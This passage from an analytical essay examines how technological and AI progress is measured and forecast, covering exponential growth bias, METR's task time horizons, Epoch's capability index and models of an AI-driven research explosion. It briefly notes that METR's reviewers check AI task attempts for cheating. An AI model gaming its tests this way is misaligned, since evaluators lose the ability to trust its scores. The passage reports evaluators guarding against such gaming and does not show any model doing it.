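Forecasts like Hanson's fit the "intuitive linear" view. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues that one reason people don't notice they are assuming a constant pace is that any short piece of an exponential curve is nearly straight. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, someone who assumes it will stay constant will underestimate the next year's progress by about 3 percent, the next decade's by 31 percent and the next century's by more than 99 percent.

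People also underestimate exponential growth in laboratory experiments. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a rapidly rising series of numbers, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often two thirds of them gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their estimates.

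In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the same bias in survey data on American families, who tended to underestimate both the interest rate implied by a loan's repayments and the future value of savings. More biased families borrowed more and saved less. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that most participants in an experiment drastically underestimated the number of infections that control measures would prevent. The error was smaller when the researchers described growth by its doubling time instead of its percentage rate, which lends some support to Kurzweil's way of presenting trends.

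These experiments are good evidence that people underestimate exponential growth, but they are not evidence that technology grows exponentially. An experimenter who makes up a series knows the right answer, but nobody knows the right curve for technology as a whole. Philippon found that a straight line forecast American total factor productivity better than an exponential, so someone with a strong linear bias would have predicted it better than someone who had learned to correct that bias. For computing, the person with the linear bias would have been wrong by many orders of magnitude.

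The bias also concerns how people extend a curve, while an equal-progress claim requires judging the past as well. Kurzweil makes several such judgements in the same essay, including that there was more technological change in the nineteenth century than in the nine centuries before it, and more in the first twenty years of the twentieth century than in all of the nineteenth. In the second claim, as in his forecast for 2000 to 2020, twenty years of progress match a century's, but he supports the claim with no measurement. As Felten's objection implies, a constant ten-year doubling would give that result for any date.

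### A grandmother's lifetime

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, drew the opposite conclusion about the same century. He wrote that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, and less still than his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and the computer, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, listed mainly the growth of computing and the birth-control pill for his own lifetime.

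Nordmann's grandmother lived about eighty years, and he was 52 when he wrote, so his comparison implies a slowdown in the rate of progress only if she saw more than one and a half times as much progress as he did. He may well have thought she had, but he was also judging the two lives by different kinds of evidence. He knew hers through the inventions that history books had already picked out, and his own through what he remembered noticing.

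Nordmann's readers noticed the second problem. One wrote that he had started with the same impression as Nordmann but changed his mind while listing what had altered people's lives since about 1957, including pacemakers, MRI scanners, container shipping, cash machines, satellite navigation and nearly painless dentistry. Another joked that the timeline printed with the article had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Neither complaint shows that progress sped up, because someone could make an equally long list for 1905 to 1957, and the importance of each item would still be a matter of opinion.

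Memory can bias these judgements in either direction. People remember the recent past in more detail, which makes it seem more eventful and may also explain why lists of milestones include more entries from recent years. But people also get used to new things. Someone who has had a cash card for thirty years no longer counts it as progress, even though they still value it.

Nordmann's view probably seems stronger because the changes that support it are easier to see. Many inventions from his grandmother's time were large objects in the house or the street, and each did something that no earlier object had done. A smartphone replaces a camera, a map, a diary and a record player, so it leaves fewer objects in view. Medical progress can be even harder to notice, because nobody sees the strokes that blood-pressure pills prevent. Nordmann wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically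 unabated", but the age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had fallen by more than half since his childhood.

Surveys that asked people the same question in 1960 and 2020 would avoid the errors of distant memory, but adaptation would still affect the answers, because each generation would judge change against the pace it was used to.

### Forecasts of AI, scored

Forecasts are easier to check than memories because forecasters write them down in advance. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

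The table gives some of the forecasts. FrontierMath tests hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The panel medians for the time horizon come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

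| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts, superforecasters, public | 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |
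| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

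The intuitive linear view predicts underestimates like these, but some of the people who made them were right to extrapolate an exponential and assumed too long a doubling time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) started from a trend in which the 50 percent time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. The trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her forecast to 24 in case doubling had sped up. By early March the best model's time horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, although the uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too low. Todd blames his own early misses mainly on a similar choice. He couldn't tell whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

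Todd admits to one error that came from thinking linearly. He had not fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as one from 10 to 20 percent, not one from 10 to 12. After a score rises from 2 to 4 percent, a forecaster who thinks in points expects 6 percent next, while one who thinks in doublings expects 8. Expecting doublings worked better in 2025, but a score cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

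People who expect progress to accelerate can also overestimate how much it will. AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its measurable predictions ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent.

For equal-progress claims, the strongest part of Todd's record is the errors that can be measured in years. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent in 2030, and they reached 94 percent in September 2026, more than three years early. Measuring the error in years avoids having to assume that each percentage point represents the same amount of progress. But it only compares a forecast with an outcome, and equal-progress claims compare progress in two periods. Someone could have predicted every score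 in the table correctly without knowing whether those eighteen months brought as much progress in AI as the previous five years.

The questions also came from one fast-moving field. For the wider economy, most of the same forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026.

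## Measures of AI capability

Todd's scores show that most forecasters expected too little of AI, but not how much AI improved. Tracking that improvement requires a measure that covers both weak and strong systems. Most tests don't, because weak systems score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent. The time horizon, from the Berkeley non-profit METR, expresses ability as the length of task that a system can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores on dozens of tests into a single number. On a chart with a linear scale, time horizons curve sharply upward while the ECI rises in a nearly straight line, so AI progress seems to be accelerating by the first measure but not by the second.

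Neither record reaches back to 2000, so neither can test Kurzweil's forecast. They can test shorter equal-progress claims about AI itself.

### How METR turns test runs into hours

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI system then attempts each task six times, a program scores the attempts, and reviewers check them for cheating.

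The next step is to fit a curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original model as

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance that the system completes a task of length *t*, *α* is higher for better systems, and *β* sets how much each doubling of length hurts. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

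*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43 percent.

| Task length (minutes) | 17 | 34 | 69 | 137 | 274 | 548 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve | 84% | 76% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 24% |

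A 50 percent chance of success on tasks of a given length is an average, and the chance can vary widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 719 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published an update with much longer tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure.

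The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months. The change from 210 days to four months raises growth from about 3.3-fold to eightfold a year.

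### How Epoch combines benchmarks

The ECI doesn't need human times. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

Here *a* is the benchmark's steepness, meaning how sharply it separates models of similar ability, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the S-shaped logistic curve. The table applies the formula to three invented models, with *a* = 1.

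| Model | Ability | Score on an easy benchmark (*D* = 1) | Score on a hard benchmark (*D* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 27% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 73% | 12% |
| C | 4 | 95% | 50% |

The models are equally far apart in ability, but progress seems to slow on the easy benchmark, with gains of 46 and then 22 points, and to accelerate on the hard one, with gains of 10 and then 38. Epoch works backward from the scores to find the abilities, difficulties and steepness values that fit them best. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. The index covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and the typical model has been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

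The unit and zero point of Epoch's index are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and 150 after Epoch changed the scale. More importantly, if every benchmark follows the same logistic curve apart from its difficulty and steepness, equal differences in the index mean equal differences in ability, as an interval scale requires. If some benchmarks follow other S-shaped curves, the same benchmark scores are compatible with different gaps in ability between models.

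### One picture on two axes

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research group Forethought, argued that the two charts are nearly the same apart from a transformed vertical axis. Ability in METR's statistical model is the logarithm of the time horizon, and this logarithm correlates well with the ECI. It also rises almost linearly with the percentage of METR's tasks that an AI model solves, at about six percentage points per doubling of the horizon. An improvement from 60 to 66 percent would roughly double the horizon, and another six points would double it again. Steady gains in the percentage solved therefore appear as exponential growth when the same results are plotted in hours.

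Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI system's ability without assuming that task difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to the log horizons on METR's chart, which gives some support to using log horizons as a measure of ability.

Lewis's main example concerns the two Claude models. If capability is proportional to the 50 percent horizon, progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5 totaled 293 units, and Opus 4.6 added another 426 in under three months. Lewis considers it absurd that a minor version change would be a larger advance than all progress from Alan Turing to Opus 4.5. He acknowledges that Opus 4.6 was above trend and that its horizon is very uncertain. On the 80 percent horizon, the step was only 40 percent as large as all earlier progress. But other releases lead to similar results. Under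 the same assumption, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about thirty times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

This is Felten's objection to Kurzweil applied to AI, and it arises for any quantity that more than doubles in one step. If Lewis's intuition about the two models is right, hours and capability can't both rise in equal steps, though the horizons could still be correct.

The choice between difference and ratio also matters for longer periods of AI progress. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds, and Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's at four minutes.

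| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019–2023 | 2023–2026 |
| Rise in the 50% horizon | 2 seconds to 4 minutes | 4 minutes to 12 hours |
| Gain by difference | 4 minutes | 715 minutes |
| Gain in doublings | 6.9 | 7.5 |

The two periods brought nearly equal progress in doublings, but the second brought about 180 times as much in minutes. The near-equality in doublings depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-2's horizon. In a January 2026 list of the measure's limits, METR researcher Thomas Kwa wrote that it hardly matters for the long-run slope whether that horizon was half a second or three seconds. It does matter for this comparison, because the first period could contain anywhere from 6.3 to 8.9 doublings across that range, which could put it behind or ahead of the second.

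### Why harder tasks take people so much longer

Lewis also has an explanation for the exponential that has little to do with AI. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability:

time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Suppose each step in difficulty multiplies human time by ten, so that tasks at levels 1, 2 and 3 take people 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes. An AI system that climbs one level a year improves at a steady pace, but its time horizon grows tenfold a year, because METR measures the horizon by how long the tasks took the people it timed, and that time grows exponentially with difficulty.

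Psychologists have found that people's response times spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that differences in ability roughly multiply those times. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks taken from METR's own code. The length of a task in hours therefore depends on the kind of worker doing it.

If every tester had been twice as fast, all of METR's time horizons would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the trend is much more reliable than the levels. An error as large as the typical difference between testers shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The analysis could not rule out that METR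 had given harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and change the doubling time.

Lewis accepts that the numbers alone don't show which axis is right. Time may be the better unit, and a mathematician may be many thousands of times better at mathematics than a child. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful. But he thinks task length is only loosely related to usefulness. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, the results of METR's studies of programmers working with AI ranged from a 20 percent loss of productivity to a 20 percent gain.

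### Did AI speed up in 2024?

Both measures bend upward in 2024, about when companies introduced reasoning models. Lewis suspects that both bends come from a change in the tests. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of faster progress than it would normally be.

Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs made up of many actions. If a system's reliability on each action rises from 90 to 95 percent, its success rate on one-action tasks rises by only 5 points, but on twenty-action tasks it rises by 24 points, from 12 percent (0.9²⁰) to 36 percent (0.95²⁰). Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks, and METR's trend steepens at about that point.

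Lewis found another sign of this join in the data. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. METR's formula has one slope for the whole range of tasks, so perfect scores on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, and it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

The ECI changed in a similar way. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the new models' strengths.

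Epoch maintains that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, and that a change in its slope means a real change in the pace of progress. It concedes that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. Epoch also looked for the acceleration in other measures, and found it in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons but not in WeirdML, a machine-learning test. Lewis thinks this pattern fits his explanation, because WeirdML is a single test with a gentle slope. The pattern would also fit a real acceleration that did not show up on one test.

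A commenter proposed scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model and refitting the index with other S-shaped curves. Lewis replied that he expected the acceleration to survive both checks, perhaps slightly weakened, but wouldn't treat that as confirmation. This makes his suggestion hard to refute. Later data count somewhat against it, because a single join between short and long tasks can explain one bend but not the further shortening of the doubling time in 2025. Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans might explain that shortening. METR has measured human times for few of its longest tasks, and Cotra notes that it more often had to guess them. If the guesses are systematically too long, recent growth looks faster than it was.

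### Natural units

Lizka Vaintrob starts from a similar point but views time horizons more favourably. She regards the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with an arbitrarily uneven mix of difficulty. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 newly solved problems. The jump could come from a real leap in mathematical ability or from a single trick that solves 60 similar problems, and the score would be the same in either case. She would use such scores to rank models and track milestones, but not to extrapolate trends.

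Time horizons are one of her exceptions, because an hour of human work means something outside the test. Others include the profits an AI agent earns and the time people save by using AI. She is doubtful about combining many benchmarks into one index, because any biases they share won't cancel out.

Natural units such as hours solve part of the problem, because nobody can rescale them at will and a claim that time horizons doubled has a definite meaning. Hours are a ratio scale for task length, but they need not be a ratio scale, or even an interval scale, for ability.

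Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks by estimating how hard each was for AI systems and comparing that with how long it takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling of task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Counting doublings approximates equal steps in difficulty better than counting minutes does, but it is still an approximation and may not hold for tasks that last weeks.

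### METR's own cautions

Kwa lists several common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI system can work on its own, and AI usually finishes much faster than people do. An employer also can't delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve would put its 99 percent horizon at about half a minute, but Kwa thinks nobody can measure this with the present tasks. Measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in them. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98 percent, and every 99 percent horizon would be zero.

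The estimates are also imprecise. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty hours. They also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it acknowledged a slight change in the quantity it was estimating (METR, 2026).

Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. They are similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Kwa estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. AI did worse on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

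Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the chart with work inside AI companies. Some forecasters convert ECI scores into horizons to cover models that METR has not measured. At 80 percent success, these converted horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap were constant, a factor of 33 would mean only a delay of about 20 months at one doubling every four months, and the doubling time would be unaffected. More seriously, Naam found that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted, so the doubling time from clean, automatically scored tasks may not apply to messy work.

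### Curves that agree until now

METR fits an exponential to its data because that curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola for models released from 2019 to March 2025. It doesn't use a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so the data give almost no information about where a ceiling would be.

The curves in the table all rise from 15 minutes to 16 hours over the past two years, but then they diverge. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes four months. On the other two, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by 5 percent on one curve and 10 percent on the other.

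| 50% horizon | Exponential | Doublings 5% faster each time | Doublings 10% faster each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| One year ago | 2.0 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Now | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| In one year | 128 hours | 235 hours | 730 hours |
| In two years | 1,024 hours | 6,700 hours | 20 million hours |
| In three years | 8,200 hours | 590,000 hours | infinite after 27 months |

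For the past, the curves disagree most where one gives 2.0 hours and another gives 1.4, which is well within METR's usual error of about a factor of two in each direction. For two years from now, their estimates range from half a working year to 10,000 working years. Better curve fitting can't remove this difference, because the measurements that would distinguish the curves don't exist yet. Kwa reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, changing only the parameter for this kind of acceleration can move the predicted date of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

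Forecasters can at least test particular curves. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo pointed out that a superexponential line in AI 2027 required an 80 percent time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. The line was too steep, since the horizon had reached only 3.1 hours by May 2026. But the horizon had still doubled about every three months since GPT-5's release, faster than the exponential trend of the time, so growth could still be superexponential.

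### Must horizons become infinite?

Kwa also considers one theoretical argument for superexponential growth a good one. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential is finite at every date, so if such an AI is ever built, horizons must eventually grow faster than any exponential.

The argument depends on what counts as success. People also fail at long tasks, and METR's testers had a 50 percent horizon of only about an hour and a half. An AI exactly as good as the testers would have the same horizon, not an infinite one. The argument works better if the horizon is the task length at which AI stops outperforming people. Suppose that, in METR's formula, AI's *α* is 2 higher than people's but its *β* is also larger, so its advantage shrinks with each doubling of task length. The two curves cross after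 2/(*β*_AI − *β*_human) doublings from one minute.

| Difference in *β* | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length at which people overtake AI | 32 minutes | 17 hours | 17,500 hours | never |

The difference in *β* shrinks by a modest amount at each step, but the horizon goes from half an hour to infinity, so an infinite horizon could arrive without any sudden leap in ability. Reaching one would show only that AI's advantage no longer shrinks on longer tasks, not that AI can do everything. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reported that AI's slope had basically caught up with the human one by Claude 4.5, but called the trend in slopes noisy and preferred to extrapolate the overall horizon.

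Neither version specifies when the acceleration starts. Horizons could grow exponentially for another decade before growing faster than that. The meaning of very long horizons is also unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, while people who spend three years on a project usually work with colleagues and get feedback from a manager. Kwa thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon would get the same help.

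### Thresholds and amounts

Many useful forecasts only predict when AI will pass some threshold. The scale used for ability doesn't affect whether a forecast such as "By 2028 an AI will complete half of a given set of month-long tasks" is true, because stretching the axis moves the curve and the threshold together. Such forecasts are also safer in the short run, when the dates given by different curves are closer together. The three curves in the table reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about 14, 11 and 8 months, and one working year (2,000 hours) in about 28, 20 and 14 months.

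The forecaster still has to choose an axis for the trend line, but later results can show whether the choice was a good one. Kwa stands by the slope of METR's long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, and by METR's original forecast of a one-month horizon in 2030. Understanding AI used the same doubling time to forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks in 2028. Neither forecast depends on the last doubling being as large an advance as the first. Understanding AI also said that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, but METR measured only that the tasks took people 5,400 times as long. Calling them 5,400 times harder assumes that difficulty is proportional to human time.

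Claims that AI progress has sped up, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, require an interval scale. So do some methods of forecasting when AI will reach a threshold. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will replace human researchers. One of their methods estimates how much each additional ECI point speeds up software research, extends that trend in a straight line, and arrives at July or December 2027. If Epoch rescaled the index so that recent models were further apart, each recent point would add less, the line would be flatter, and the date could change even though the models were the same. Another of their methods doesn't use the index. It extrapolates the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated to various degrees, and arrives at late 2027. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both methods rely on reports from inside AI companies.

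Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) uses the ECI to examine whether AI could accelerate its own development without extra computing power. It describes a loop in which a higher ECI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI has sped up research at the company. Davidson concludes from this estimate that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in labour. Calling the rise moderate assumes that ECI points are equal steps. If the recent points were larger steps than earlier ones, the first link would be weaker than he thinks and the last link stronger by the same factor. The size of an ECI point cancels out over the whole loop, so it does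 not affect his larger question of whether extra research labour leads to AI that supplies still more labour. That can be measured without deciding how much more capable the AI has become.

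## Progress counted in years of ordinary research

Counting progress in years requires no scale of capability. A period contains *N* years of progress if it ends at the level that *N* years at a baseline rate would have reached. Suppose a laboratory working at its usual pace would take four years to build systems A, B, C and D, finishing one each year. If it finishes D after two years instead, those two years contained four years of ordinary progress, regardless of whether the step from A to B was larger than the step from C to D.

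If *x₀(t)* is the level that the baseline reaches after *t* years and *x₁(T)* is the level actually reached after *T* years, then

*N* = *x₀*⁻¹(*x₁(T)*)

Relabelling the levels with any other numbers in the same order changes *x₀* and *x₁* together but does not change *N*. Calculating *N* therefore requires only an ordering of the states, provided that both histories pass through the same states. Kurzweil's years "at today's rate" were different because each stood for a fixed amount of progress.

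The years counted under this definition may contain unequal amounts of progress, so "four years in two" gives only a speed relative to the baseline. Measuring that speed also requires knowing the baseline, but once AI has changed research, nobody can observe where research would have stood without it.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed claim of this kind. They ask readers to imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. People would walk on the moon in mid-1929, the Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Human thought and institutions would not speed up to match, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version in which the century still takes a hundred years but everyone is awake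 for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They then apply the same compression to the future. They think AI will probably produce, in under ten years, the progress the world would make by 2125 if technology kept improving at roughly the last century's rate. The ten years start soon after AI's total research effort matches that of all human researchers, which they expect within two decades.

The argument starts from the growth of research effort, which is about 4 percent a year for humans. The estimate for AI is 25-fold a year, which is a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models multiplied by 2.5-fold growth in the computing power available to run them. The claim that AI effort grows 600 times faster comes from comparing 2,400 percent with 4 percent. Comparing doubling times instead, about 2.6 months with nearly 18 years, makes it about 80 times faster. On either comparison,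 AI would account for most research effort soon after matching the human contribution.

In their conservative case, they assume that growth slows to fivefold a year for the decade after that point, which still multiplies effort by about ten million. Their aggressive case keeps the 25-fold yearly rate, which multiplies effort by about a hundred trillion.

To turn effort into technology, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

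*A′/A* = *αS*^0.75 · *A*^(−2.4)

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by total factor productivity, *S* is research effort, and *α* is a constant. The power 0.75 reflects duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers achieve only about thirty times as much. The power −2.4 reflects ideas getting harder to find. If effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4/2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. At that rate, a century of ordinary research raises productivity about 3.5-fold.

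MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of ordinary progress into a decade takes at least a 600-fold rise in research effort, or roughly a doubling every year. Solving their equation exactly for steady growth raises the requirement to about 2,700-fold, which their conservative case still easily exceeds. They estimate that this case would produce more than 300 years of ordinary progress, while the exact solution gives about 280.

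The result depends much more on whether thinking can replace experiments. The paper's footnotes give two variants of the equation, and the table shows what each implies for the same ten-million-fold rise.

| Assumption about research | Ordinary years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| Thinking alone drives research | 280 |
| Laboratory equipment and physical labour matter too, and do not grow | 170 |
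| Each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the growth rate | 70 |

The last row describes research made up largely of experiments that have to be done one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the idea to Phil Trammell and concede that their case is no longer clear if research works this way. They note that growth would end the decade at 19.6 percent a year, a little above ten times the normal 1.5 percent. But growth reaches that rate only gradually, so the decade as a whole produces less than a century of ordinary progress. The variant also leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which would lower the figure further.

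The main reply is that abundant thinking would change how people run experiments. If laboratory time were the scarce input, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data or run simulations. This argument is plausible for materials science, where good simulations exist, but weaker for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

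### Fields that move at different speeds

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and drug development and high-energy physics least. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so the world could make a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none.

When fields speed up by different amounts, a decade's progress does not match any single point on the ordinary timeline. Suppose that in one decade mathematics reaches the level it would ordinarily have reached after 300 years, computing 200, materials 60 and medicine 20. No year of the ordinary future has both 300-year mathematics and 20-year medicine, so there is no definite number of years by which technology as a whole has advanced. Any overall figure must still lie between 20 and 300 years, because every field has advanced by at least 20 and none by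 more than 300. A narrower estimate requires weighting the fields. Equal weights give 145 years, but if medicine counts for 70 percent and the other fields for 10 percent each, the average is 70.

Total factor productivity uses prices to weight fields, which can give less weight to the fastest ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that a sector may shrink as it becomes more productive. Suppose people spend half their money on each of two goods and always buy them in the same proportion. If one becomes a hundred times cheaper to make and the other doesn't change, the cost of the bundle falls from 1 to 0.505, so productivity roughly doubles, which is about 55 years of ordinary progress. Even if the first good became free, the cost would only fall to 0.5. A few fast fields can produce a century's worth of productivity growth only if people shift their spending towards what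 those fields produce, or if the fast fields speed up the slow ones.

For someone preparing for the consequences, the count for each field is more useful than the total. A decade that brought a century of progress in weapons design and only ten years' worth in medicine would be dangerous whatever the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that decisions will not keep up, which could happen even if only some fields move very fast.

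### Which century?

The baseline matters even for a single field. Suppose the level of technology depends only on the total research effort so far, with no duplication. A century at today's effort adds up to 100 years of today's effort, so a decade needs ten times the present amount. If effort would have grown continuously by 4 percent a year, the century's total is

(e^(0.04 × 100) − 1)/0.04 ≈ 1,340

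years of today's effort, and the decade needs 134 times the present amount.

| Yearly growth of effort in the baseline century | Total, in years of today's effort | Effort needed throughout the decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 times today's |
| 2% | 319 | 32 times |
| 4% | 1,340 | 134 times |
| 5% | 2,950 | 295 times |

Two people who promise "a century in a decade" can therefore differ by a factor of thirteen or more in what they are promising. A decade with ten times today's effort counts as a century under the first row's baseline but only 40 years under the third row's.

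MacAskill and Moorhouse chose the demanding version, since their baseline includes 4 percent growth in researchers. Accounting for duplicated work, that version needs about 250 times today's research effort throughout the decade. They describe the baseline as a continuation of the last century's rate, but keeping productivity growing at 1.25 percent requires an ever larger research workforce. With a constant workforce, their equation gives a 1.8-fold rise in productivity over the century instead of a 3.5-fold rise. The growing workforce would achieve a 1.8-fold rise in 46 years.

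Cumulative research effort gives another way to test Kurzweil's forecast. If effort had grown by 4 percent a year since 1900, the twentieth century would have contained about 25 years of effort at the level of 2000, and the next twenty years about 31. The forecast holds if progress is measured by the amount of effort added, since the next twenty years add about a quarter more than the century did. It fails if progress is measured by the ratio of growth in accumulated effort, which rises 55-fold over the century and 2.2-fold over the next twenty years. Counting in years of ordinary research makes the comparison trivial, because this growth path is itself the baseline, so the century counts as 100 years and the next period as 20.

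### METR's assessment of Anthropic

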